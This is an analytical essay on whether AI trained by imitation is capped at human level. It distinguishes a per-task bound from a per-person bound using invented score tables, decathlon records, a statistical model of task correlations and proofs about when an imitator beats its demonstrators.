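# Two readings of the human ceiling on imitation learning: the best human at each task, or any single human

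## Imitation learning and the claim that humans set its ceiling

Imitation learning trains an AI system to produce what a person would produce in the same situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin this way, by learning to continue a text as its human author did. People often claim that such a system can never become more capable than the people it imitates. This claim has two meanings, which a small example can distinguish.

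Suppose a developer trains a model on the collected writing of a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer, and the training goes well. The model reviews a lease about as well as the lawyer, or perhaps slightly worse, plans a synthesis about as well as the chemist, and fixes a bug about as well as the programmer. It stays within "human level" in each field, since it doesn't beat any of the three at their own work. But the lawyer can't plan a synthesis, the chemist would miss the break clause in the lease, and the programmer can't do either task. The model is far more broadly able than any one of them, and there may be nobody alive who could do all three jobs as well.

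### How a model learns by imitation

A *demonstrator* is a person whose behaviour or writing the model learns to imitate. The model learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) treat the demonstrator as a policy too. For them, a good imitator is one under which events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge.

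The most basic method is behaviour cloning. A developer records what demonstrators did and in which situations, then adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. In *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

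Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations, $h$ is what the system has observed so far, $g$ is the task, $a$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable settings $\theta$. The penalty is about 0.69 if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave a probability of 0.9.

The formula has no term for the quality of an action. It weights a blunder in the data exactly as much as a brilliant move, and it penalizes a policy for putting its probability on a better action than the one the demonstrator took. Most of the intuition behind the ceiling comes from this.

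In a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training text. A *base model* is a language model with this training and no other. It differs from a robot arm that learns to grasp a cup from one operator, because it imitates a great many people at once. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, make this their starting point: developers train the model to mimic a group, and no single member of it. With $k$ demonstrators, they write the behaviour that the model learns to match as a mixture:

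$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

The term $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ would write $y$ after the text $x$, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from demonstrator $i$. When $x$ is a lease, $g$ is close to 1 for the lawyer and close to 0 for the other two, so the target is very nearly what the lawyer would write. This works without anyone labeling the lawyer as the expert, because lawyers write most of what people write about leases.

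The economist Tom Cunningham writes in his blog post *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that a language model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. The model's answers reflect who writes about a subject, and in some subjects the people who write most are not the ones who know most.

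### Why people expect a ceiling, and why some want one

When people answer a question or play chess, they are trying to be right or to win, but the model is trained to match the distribution of what people produce. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this difference as the reason one might assume that a model can at best equal an expert, then shows exceptions.

Specialists in imitation learning mostly assume that the demonstrator sets the limit on an imitator's performance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call it a common point of confusion that an agent trained to mimic an expert might outperform that expert, and write that such an agent is generally not designed to. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot hands, treats the demonstrations as an upper bound that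 the policy cannot exceed. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "ceiling" and warns that even perfect imitation reproduces the expert's mistakes. An earlier safety paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), accepts the same principle but notes that an imitator can still outperform people by doing what they do faster and with fewer lapses.

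Developers of language models have adopted the claim. The Chinese company DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model trained to replicate human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans likely cannot, on its own, produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They suggest that a model trained on the best human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained on that of 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on that of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to get from each stage to the next, and a model that only copies what they had already written cannot do that.

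These writers agree more in wording than in substance. When one operator teaches a robot one task, "no better than the demonstrator" has a single meaning. Silver and Sutton are concerned with the limit of what people collectively know, which no one person has ever known in full. The textbook definition hides this difference because Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis allow any number of demonstrators and call them collectively "the expert". If the expert is a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer taken together, a model can fail to outperform "the expert" and still outclass each of the three.

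*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against any ceiling at all, even in a single field. Human writing is partly a record of the world, and the world can be harder to predict than the writer. The supplement uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never worked out the law behind its motion. A model trained to predict the next number in Brahe's journal would predict better the more accurately it captured how planets move, so training would push it towards a law that Brahe himself did not have.

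This seems right about what the training objective favours, but training may not achieve it in practice. The same supplement concedes that language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Its other main example, the Go program AlphaGo, is weaker evidence. AlphaGo learned from human games and beat the best players, but programs of that kind also play against themselves and learn from who wins, which Cunningham rightly does not count as imitation.

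The ceiling is a defect for anyone trying to build the strongest possible system, but some safety writers see it as an advantage. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would endanger humanity, partly because they regard being indistinguishable from a human as a safe training target. A system that can do only what people can do is also one that people have some experience of handling. Others accept the safety benefit but regret the limit on capability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which proposes using models to predict humans, identifies the basic problem with pure imitation as the lack of any reason to expect it to go beyond the people imitated. According to the 2018 paper on reward modeling, imitators would probably lose out to stronger systems in the long run, though they might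 serve as research assistants for safety work in the meantime.

A human ceiling on imitation learning, if there is one, does not guarantee that a model will get close to it, and many imitators perform well below their demonstrators. Small errors can lead an imitator into situations that no demonstrator faced, where it has nothing to copy, so, as *Physical AI* warns, a low imitation error does not ensure success at the task.

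### Imitation and training by reward

All of this concerns only imitation. Developers can also train a model by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a scoring rule grades the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even if no demonstrator has ever behaved that way.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clean example, since DeepSeek took a base model and went straight to reward, skipping the usual stage of worked human solutions. For each question the model produced 16 answers. An automatic check scored each one, mainly on whether the final answer was correct, with a further reward for laying it out in the required format. Training then compared each score with the group:

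$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, regardless of how a person would have reasoned. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, well above the average human entrant. That comparison doesn't show how the model did against the best entrants, but it does show how much ability can come from the second kind of training.

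Cunningham points out that training on example answers that a company pays people to write is still imitation, with extra weight on a particular group of demonstrators. If the company instead pays people to *rate* the model's answers and trains on the ratings, it has moved from imitation to reward, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Ratings may impose a different ceiling, set by what people can judge rather than what they can do. Silver and Sutton argue that a model graded by human opinion cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards based on measured outcomes instead, such as exam results or the strength of a material.

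The leading models of 2026 were trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, already described all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive base. That penalty can be weak. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero its weight was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the reference changed as the model did. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI credits the model to work on pre-training (the imitation stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.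 These results can't settle whether imitation has a ceiling, because imitation was only part of the model's training.

So the question is about base models and proposals to build advanced systems by imitation alone. Even base models are getting harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, technical documentation, source code and examples that experienced professionals made for the purpose. It also included material generated by the company's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If an earlier model used reward to learn a skill that no person has, a later one could acquire that skill by imitation, so the claim that humans set the ceiling assumes that the demonstrators are human.

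### Whose ability sets the ceiling

The human ceiling on imitation learning could mean the level of the demonstrators in the training data or the level of everyone alive. Zhang and colleagues trained a small chess model to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players rated 1000 or below. When set to nearly always choose the move it gave the highest probability, the model played at a rating of about 1500. That is clearly above all its demonstrators but well below the strongest humans, since the researchers' testing used a program that imitates players from the same website rated between 1900 and 2000. The claim that this model "exceeded human ability" is therefore true only if "human" refers to its demonstrators.

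A base model trained on much of the public internet has a far wider set of demonstrators, so the two groups come closer to coinciding. They still differ, because many very skilled people write little, and those who write leave things out. In Cunningham's formal model, a computer with access to only part of what a person has observed does worse than that person, on average, on questions outside the record. The data could therefore set a ceiling below what the demonstrators can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds a still wider group, every human who could conceivably exist. A model asked to predict the work of a more capable future scientist might produce something that no one in its data could have written, but that some possible person could.

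Does a model trained only to imitate people stay below the best human at each task, or below what a single person could do across all of them? Which of these limits do the safety arguments for imitation depend on?

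## The two bounds defined

The *demonstrator ceiling* is the claim that imitators cannot outdo those they imitate. To state it exactly, we need scores for $N$ people and the model on each of $T$ tasks. Person $i$ scores $s_i(t)$ on task $t$, and the model scores $m(t)$, with higher scores better.

The *per-task bound* holds if, on each task taken separately, the model does no better than the best person at that task:

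$$m(t) \le \max_i s_i(t) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

The *per-person bound* holds if the model can do no more than some one person could do. It comes in two forms, because there is more than one way to compare two sets of scores. In the *average form*, the model's mean score over all the tasks is no higher than the highest mean score of any one person:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} m(t) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s_i(t)$$

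In the *profile form*, one person matches or beats the model on every task:

$$\text{for some person } i:\quad m(t) \le s_i(t) \ \text{ for every task } t$$

The average form lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. The profile form requires one person who could take over any of the model's tasks without the work getting worse.

The $N$ people could be the demonstrators or everyone alive, and adding people never makes the bounds harder to satisfy. The chess model that learned from weak players exceeded the per-task bound set by its demonstrators, but not the one set by everyone alive. The bounds also depend on which tasks are listed and how finely the list divides the work.

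### "For every task, some person" and "some person, for every task"

The per-task bound and the profile form use the same ingredients in a different order. With the logician's symbols $\forall$ ("for every") and $\exists$ ("there is"), they look like this:

$$\text{per-task bound:}\quad \forall t\ \exists i:\ m(t) \le s_i(t)$$

$$\text{profile form:}\quad \exists i\ \forall t:\ m(t) \le s_i(t)$$

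The order determines whether the person may change from task to task. Suppose a sceptic thinks the model has passed human ability and a defender thinks it hasn't. Under the per-task bound, the sceptic first names a task, such as planning a synthesis, and the defender then looks for anyone who can do it as well as the model. When the sceptic moves on to leases, the defender can choose someone else. Under the profile form, the defender must name one person at the start, and the sceptic may then pick any task on the list.

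The per-task bound allows a different person to at least match the model on each task, whereas the profile form requires one person to do so on every task. With three people and three tasks, there are 27 ways to assign a person to each task, and only 3 of them use the same person throughout. The per-task bound holds if any of the 27 works, but the profile form holds only if one of those 3 does. With 1,000 people and 10 tasks, there are $10^{30}$ possible assignments under the per-task bound and 1,000 under the profile form.

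"It can't do anything that a human can't do" can naturally express either claim, so someone who accepts the sentence in the per-task sense can easily go on to rely on it in the profile sense.

### Three people and three models

The lawyer, the chemist and the programmer from the opening example can now have scores. The numbers are invented, out of 100.

| | Law | Chemistry | Code | Mean | Per-task bound | Average form | Profile form |
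|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 30 | 46.7 | | | |
| Chemist | 25 | 85 | 30 | 46.7 | | | |
| Programmer | 20 | 30 | 95 | 48.3 | | | |
| Best on each task | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90.0 | | | |
| Model A | 88 | 84 | 93 | 88.3 | holds | broken | broken |
| Model B | 92 | 10 | 10 | 37.3 | broken | holds | broken |
| Model C | 80 | 20 | 25 | 41.7 | holds | holds | holds |

Model A scores below the specialist in every column, so the per-task bound holds. But its mean of 88.3 is higher than the best mean among the three people, the programmer's 48.3. A good imitator of many specialists should show this pattern. Researchers call it *transcendence* when an imitator's average is higher than that of each of its demonstrators.

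Model B is a narrow system. It beats the lawyer at law by two points, which breaks the per-task bound, but it is nearly useless at everything else, so its mean is low enough to stay within the average form. Model C is like a slightly worse version of the lawyer, who scores at least as well in all three columns, so Model C satisfies every bound.

The profile form implies the other two bounds. If the lawyer matches or beats a model on every task, then at least one person matches or beats it on each task, so the per-task bound holds. The lawyer's mean is also at least as high as the model's, and the best mean in the group is at least as high as the lawyer's, so the average form holds too. Neither the per-task bound nor the average form implies the other, since Model A satisfies only the per-task bound and Model B satisfies only the average form.

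Even together, the two don't imply the profile form. A model that scored 60 in law, 60 in chemistry and 20 in code would score below the specialist in each subject, and its mean of 46.7 would be below the programmer's. But none of the three people can reach 60 in both law and chemistry.

The profile form is also by far the most restrictive. If scores can range from 0 to the specialist's mark in each column, fewer than a fifth of the combinations that satisfy the per-task bound also satisfy the profile form. That fraction would shrink further with more fields and more specialists who each know only their own field.

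### Four grades of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" describes performance above the ceiling, and it has the same ambiguity. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. He treats a task as a question $q$ with a correct numerical answer $a(q)$. The computer answers $\bar{a}(q)$, person $i$ answers $\hat{a}_i(q)$, and the error is the squared distance from the correct answer. $E$ is an average over all questions or a chosen subset. A computer reaches a grade when its average error, $E[(a-\bar{a})^2]$, is no larger than the quantity in the last column.

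| Grade | What the computer has to match | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The error of the average person | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of the group's average answer | $E\left[\left(a-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{a}_i\right)^2\right]$ |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The smallest error that anyone makes on each question, averaged over questions | $E\left[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2\right]$ |

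The super-strong formula here corrects the one on Cunningham's page, which takes the smallest difference and then squares it, instead of squaring the differences first. If one person overshoots by 10 and another undershoots by 1, the differences are −10 and 1, so his version squares −10 and gives 100, although the second person was only 1 away. His label, "error of best human by question", fits the corrected version.

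Cunningham notes that medium and strong cannot be ranked. Suppose one person always guesses 3 too high and another always guesses 3 too low. Their average answer is right, while each person has a squared error of 9, so the average answer is harder to match than the best person. Now suppose one person is always 1 too high and the other is always 9 too high. Their average answer is 5 too high, a squared error of 25, while the better of the two has a squared error of 1, so the best person is harder to match.

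The last two grades, strong and super-strong, correspond to the bounds. Ties aside, a model is superhuman in the strong sense exactly when it breaks the average form, because both compare it with the one person who does best overall. The super-strong sense moves the $\min_i$ inside the average, so a different person can be the best on each question. The same change of order separates the profile form from the per-task bound.

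Super-strong matches the per-task bound less closely, because it is still an average over questions. Suppose that on nine of ten questions somebody knows the exact answer, and on the tenth the closest anyone gets is 2 away. A model that misses each of the nine by 1 and gets the tenth exactly right has an average squared error of 0.9, while taking the best person's answer to each question gives 0.4. The model isn't super-strong, even though it beat everyone on the tenth question, which may be the one that matters.

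The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the best people miss nine questions by 1 and the tenth by 10, their average squared error is 10.9. A model that misses the nine by 2 and gets the tenth right averages 3.6, so it counts as super-strong even though it does worse than the best people on nine of the ten questions.

A model that does strictly better than the super-strong standard must exceed the per-task bound on at least one task, but a model that falls short of the standard may exceed that bound too. Using Cunningham's option of averaging over a subset, and applying the test to each task separately, fixes this problem.

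On some questions, a model can reach the super-strong grade only by tying the best human, because human judgment defines the right answer. Cunningham's examples are the meaning of an ordinary sentence and content moderation, where the standard is often a majority vote among paid raters. At least one rater agrees with the majority on each post, so the best rater for that post makes no error. A model can still agree with the majority more often across posts than any single rater does.

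Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong grades by averaging out people's errors and combining their expertise. He thinks the super-strong grade requires more. The model might fill in answers between what different people know, start from assumptions that fit the world better than people's do, or draw on knowledge that people use but can't put into words. If he is right, the average form of the per-person bound is the easy one for an imitator to exceed.

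Whether an AI looks superhuman in a published comparison can depend on which people represent humans. Cunningham cites two human scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best AI score he knew of when he wrote was 84%, which would have passed as superhuman if the student had been the only comparison.

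### What a person "could" do

The per-person bound compares the model with what one person could do. The scores in the table depend on whether "could" means what the person can do today from memory, what they can do with reference works and time to read them, or what they might do after years of study.

Reference works mostly help people outside their own field. A chemistry textbook and a free week will help a lawyer with a synthesis, but a chemist already knows what is in the textbook. Suppose that reference works add 25 points to each person's score in the two fields outside their own. The highest mean then rises from 48.3 to 65, while the best score on each task stays the same. If the three people worked from memory, a model that scored 85 in law, 40 in chemistry and 50 in code would break both forms of the per-person bound. With the reference works, the lawyer scores 90, 45 and 55, so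 the same model satisfies both forms, although Model A still breaks them.

Some examples of superhuman breadth depend on how much time and help the human is allowed. Cunningham lists tasks that language models can do and that likely no human can do "without help". One is to write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a particular television show, which he says arguably no human can do. That seems too strong, since a competent poet who watched the episode could write one in an afternoon. But no poet could immediately write one about whatever episode of whatever show they are given. His other example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, which he thought possible in principle but had not seen anyone confirm. A scholar with dictionaries and grammars for both languages might manage that too, though slowly.

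The help has to exclude the model itself. Otherwise, a lawyer using Model A could do anything Model A can do, and the per-person bound would hold for every model.

Allowing years of study raises the bound much further. If one gifted person could in time reach 80 in all three fields, any model that scored 80 or less in each would satisfy the profile form. If one person could eventually match the best human at everything, the defender could name that person for every task, and the profile form would be the same as the per-task bound. The two bounds differ because nobody lives long enough to master every field. If it takes ten years to reach the top of a field and a working life lasts forty, one person can reach the top of only four of the many fields that exist.

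The economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), gives a reason to expect the per-task and per-person bounds to move apart over time, even with no change in human talent. If knowledge accumulates as technology advances, each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly, but both reduce what one person can do alone, so innovation comes to depend more on teams. Jones was writing about economic growth, but his argument also applies to the two bounds. As a field advances, the best score in it rises, while the share of all fields that one person can master falls.

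Retraining also seems to have a drawback beyond the years it takes. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' new work tends to have less impact the further it moves from their earlier work. This "pivot penalty" appears across fields and career stages, and among researchers who collaborate as well as those who don't. Impact is only a rough stand-in for skill, and someone who spent a decade retraining might escape the penalty. Still, the finding is evidence against treating an expert in one subject as a potential expert in all of them.

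A sensible default is to count what a living person can do now, with ordinary reference works and a reasonable amount of time. Limiting people to memory would be unfair to them, since a language model has in effect already read the reference works. Allowing them years of further study would be too generous, because the model would then be compared with a person who doesn't exist yet and, for most combinations of fields, never will exist.

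### How far apart the bounds are

The decathlon is a rare case where the gap between the two bounds can be measured directly, because its scoring tables put ten athletic events on a single scale of points. Kevin Mayer of France set the men's world record of 9,126 points in 2018. An imaginary athlete who equalled the world record in each of the ten events, as those records stood in 2026, would score 12,687. He would satisfy the per-task bound, since he doesn't beat the record holder in any event, and would score 39% more than Mayer did.

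Some of that difference comes from the format. Decathletes compete in ten events over two days and run the 1500 metres last, when they are already tired. A fairer comparison uses only marks set during decathlons. The best of these in each event add up to 10,685 points, still 17% more than Mayer's total. None of the ten marks belongs to Mayer, which shows that a person can have the best average without being the best at any one event.

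Intellectual work has no such scoring tables, but a simple statistical model gives a rough idea of the gap. Assume that scores on every task follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation $r$. One way to produce such scores is to add a general ability $g_i$, which a person brings to every task, to a separate ability $e_i(t)$ for each task:

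$$s_i(t) = \sqrt{r}\, g_i + \sqrt{1-r}\; e_i(t)$$

When $r$ is 1, people differ only in general ability, so the best person at one task is the best at all of them. When $r$ is 0, skill at one task gives no information about skill at another.

Now average a person's scores over $T$ tasks. The general part is the same every time, so it survives the averaging. The separate parts are high on some tasks and low on others, and largely cancel. The variance of a person's mean score is therefore smaller than the variance of a single score:

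$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean score}) = r + \frac{1-r}{T}$$

The next ingredient is how far the best of $N$ people stands above the average. Let $M_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from the normal distribution, in standard deviations. It has no exact general formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

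$$M_N \approx \left(0.2069 \ln(\ln N) + 0.942\right)^4$$

For 1,000 people this comes to 3.24. On each task, then, the best of the 1,000 scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and so does a model that equals the best person on every task. For the best all-rounder, the same maximum applies to a narrower distribution. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, the expected maximum grows or shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, so

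$$\text{mean score of the best person} \approx M_N \sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{T}}$$

With 1,000 people, 10 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the square root is about 0.61 and the best person's mean is about 1.97. On a given task, about 1 person in 1,700 reaches a score of 3.24, and about 1 in 41 reaches 1.97. So a model within the per-task bound could match the group's best specialist on every task, while the best all-rounder performs, on average, like the best of forty people.

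The result depends heavily on the correlation. These are the figures for 1,000 people and 10 tasks, in standard deviations:

| Correlation between tasks | Best on each task | Best person's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| 0.19 | 3.24 | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| 0.3 | 3.24 | 1.97 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 3.24 | 2.40 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

The 0.19 is the median correlation between pairs of subjects in Rusche and Ziegler's *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2023). They gave 1,450 people in Germany a quiz on 16 subjects, with questions such as the chemical symbol for lithium and the number of symphonies Beethoven wrote. Chemistry and physics had the highest correlation, at 0.52, and chemistry and modern literature the lowest, at 0.01. When they grouped the subjects into broad domains, science correlated at 0.29 with both the humanities and civics, which correlated at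 0.56 with each other.

The figures for single subjects are probably somewhat too low. Each subject had only 6 to 12 questions, and several of the scales were unreliable, which weakens any correlation. Rusche and Ziegler advise against interpreting scores for single subjects.

Tests of ability tend to correlate more strongly with each other than tests of knowledge do. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis, pools 47,231 correlations from 122 test batteries of cognitive abilities and mathematical skills. All the average correlations were positive, and most were between 0.3 and 0.5 or higher. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore at the low end for mental abilities and close to what Rusche and Ziegler found between science and the other domains, so it is a reasonable middle choice.

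The relevant correlation is the one among very able people, which may be lower. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* says that correlations among tests are typically weaker in people with higher general intelligence, a pattern called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Rusche and Ziegler's data are consistent with this. Among 415 members of Mensa, a society for people with an IQ of 130 or more, the correlation between science and the humanities was 0.20, compared with 0.31 among the other participants. But selecting people for high ability narrows the range of scores, which can lower a correlation by itself. The pattern is also disputed, and *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* reports little support for it in that age group.

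All these correlations come from quizzes and aptitude tests, and the gap between the two bounds is probably wider for professional skills. Knowing Beethoven's symphonies doesn't make anyone worse at chemistry, but someone who spends years becoming a good lawyer can't spend that time in a laboratory. This lowers the correlation between professional skills, possibly below zero, as in the invented table of the lawyer, the chemist and the programmer. The bell curve also fits professional skills poorly, since most people cannot plan a chemical synthesis at all.

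A larger group also widens the gap. For 100 million people, the upper limit of Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximation, and still with 10 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the best score on each task is about 5.69 and the best person's mean is about 3.46. The ratio between the two is unchanged, but the gap grows from 1.27 to 2.23 standard deviations. Adding tasks has less effect. With 1,000 people and infinitely many tasks, the best person's mean would fall only from 1.97 to about 1.78, because averaging across tasks doesn't remove differences in general ability.

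These figures concern the average form, but a model can break the profile form at a much lower level of skill. A model that only just reaches the top tenth of people on each of the 10 tasks scores 1.28 on each. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.3, that score is far below the best person's on every task and well below the best all-rounder's mean, so the model breaks neither the per-task bound nor the average form. But under the same assumptions, only about 1 person in 9,000 is in the top tenth on all 10 tasks, so the chance that a group of 1,000 includes such a person is about one in nine.

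## How imitating many specialists passes the best individual

Model A nearly matches each specialist at that specialist's own work. Whether imitation produces such a model depends on who writes about which subjects and on how the model turns its probabilities into answers.

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence with a reward $r(x,y)$, a score for giving the answer $y$ to the question $x$. Let $R(f_i)$ be the average score that demonstrator $f_i$ would earn on a test, and let $\hat f$ be the trained model. Transcendence means

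$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is the average form of the per-person bound being broken, with the demonstrators as the people and the test questions as the tasks.

### Why an exact copy of everyone can't beat the best person

Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the demonstrators answer the same questions equally often, a perfect imitator of the group never transcends. A perfect imitator has unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it.

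1. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 60% of the recorded answers to a question are A and 40% are B, and the model gives A the probability $p$, its average penalty is $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.6$.
2. When $k$ demonstrators answer equally often, the frequencies in the data are the plain average of their individual probabilities, so $\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i(y \mid x)$.
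3. An expected reward is each answer's probability times its reward, added up. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards, and $R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(f_i)$.
4. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so $R(\hat f) \le \max_i R(f_i)$.

A perfect imitator of the lawyer and the chemist would do as well as someone who tossed a coin to decide which of them should answer each question, so about half of the legal questions would go to the chemist.

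The argument requires each person's share of the answers to be the same for every question, but the two shares needn't be equal. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the answers on every subject, the model's score would be a weighted average of the two people's scores, which can't exceed the higher one. Zhang and colleagues noted that transcendence might become possible without the assumption of fixed shares, and left that case to later work.

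### When people write about what they know

Lawyers write far more about leases than chemists do, so $g(i \mid x)$, demonstrator $i$'s share of the text about $x$, changes with the question. A perfect imitator's expected reward on question $x$ is

$$r_x(\hat f) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, r_x(f_i)$$

where $r_x(f_i)$ is demonstrator $i$'s expected reward on that question.

Suppose that the lawyer and the chemist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 0.55. If 90% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, the imitator scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$ in both. The result for any share $w$ is $0.2 + 0.7w$:

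| Specialist's share of the text on their field | Imitator's score | Best person's average | Specialist's score in own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

With a share above one half, the imitator beats both people on average. It never beats the lawyer at law or the chemist at chemistry, and this isn't an accident of the numbers. On each question, a perfect imitator's expected reward is a weighted average of the demonstrators' rewards on that same question, so it can't be higher than the best of them. Varying the shares lets a perfect imitator break the average form, but no choice of shares lets it break the per-task bound. (This assumes that $y$ is a complete answer, so that the model doesn't switch from one demonstrator to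 another partway through.)

Abreu and colleagues call this route to transcendence *skill selection*. The model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. The wording of a question is evidence about who would be discussing it. Cunningham quotes the blogger ryxcommar's remark that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions, just as it answers Spanish questions in Spanish. Cunningham expects the same effect outside text. If paediatric radiologists label children's scans and veterinary radiologists label animals' scans, a model trained on all the labels could outperform any single radiologist.

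Whether the model transcends also depends on the test's mix of questions. On a test of law alone, the lawyer scores 0.90 and the imitator 0.83. With 90% shares, the imitator beats both people only if neither field makes up 90% or more of the questions.

Adding fields makes the best individual easier to beat. Suppose there are ten fields, each with one specialist who is right 90% of the time there and 20% of the time everywhere else. Each specialist averages 0.27 across all ten. If specialists write 90% of the text on their own fields, an imitator scores 0.83. It beats every individual as long as specialists write more than a tenth of that text. At a share of 30% it scores 0.41, well below a specialist's 0.90 in their own field but above any individual's average.

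### The condition on who writes what

For two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can transcend only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\right] > 0$$

The first bracket is $a$'s advantage over $b$ on question $x$, which is negative when $b$ is better. The second bracket is how much more of the text about $x$ comes from $a$ than from $b$. Their product is positive when the better person on a question also writes more about it, and negative when the worse person does. $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages the product over the questions in the test.

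With 90% shares, the lawyer's advantage on a legal question is 0.7 and the difference in shares is 0.8, so their product is 0.56. On a chemistry question, the advantage and the difference both change sign, so the product is again 0.56. With equal shares, the difference is zero on every question, so the condition fails.

The proof compares the model with each person in turn. The model's score differs from $a$'s only through the questions on which it copies $b$, so to beat $a$ it needs

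$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[g(b \mid x)\big(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a)\big)\right] > 0$$

To beat $b$ it needs the same inequality with the letters exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

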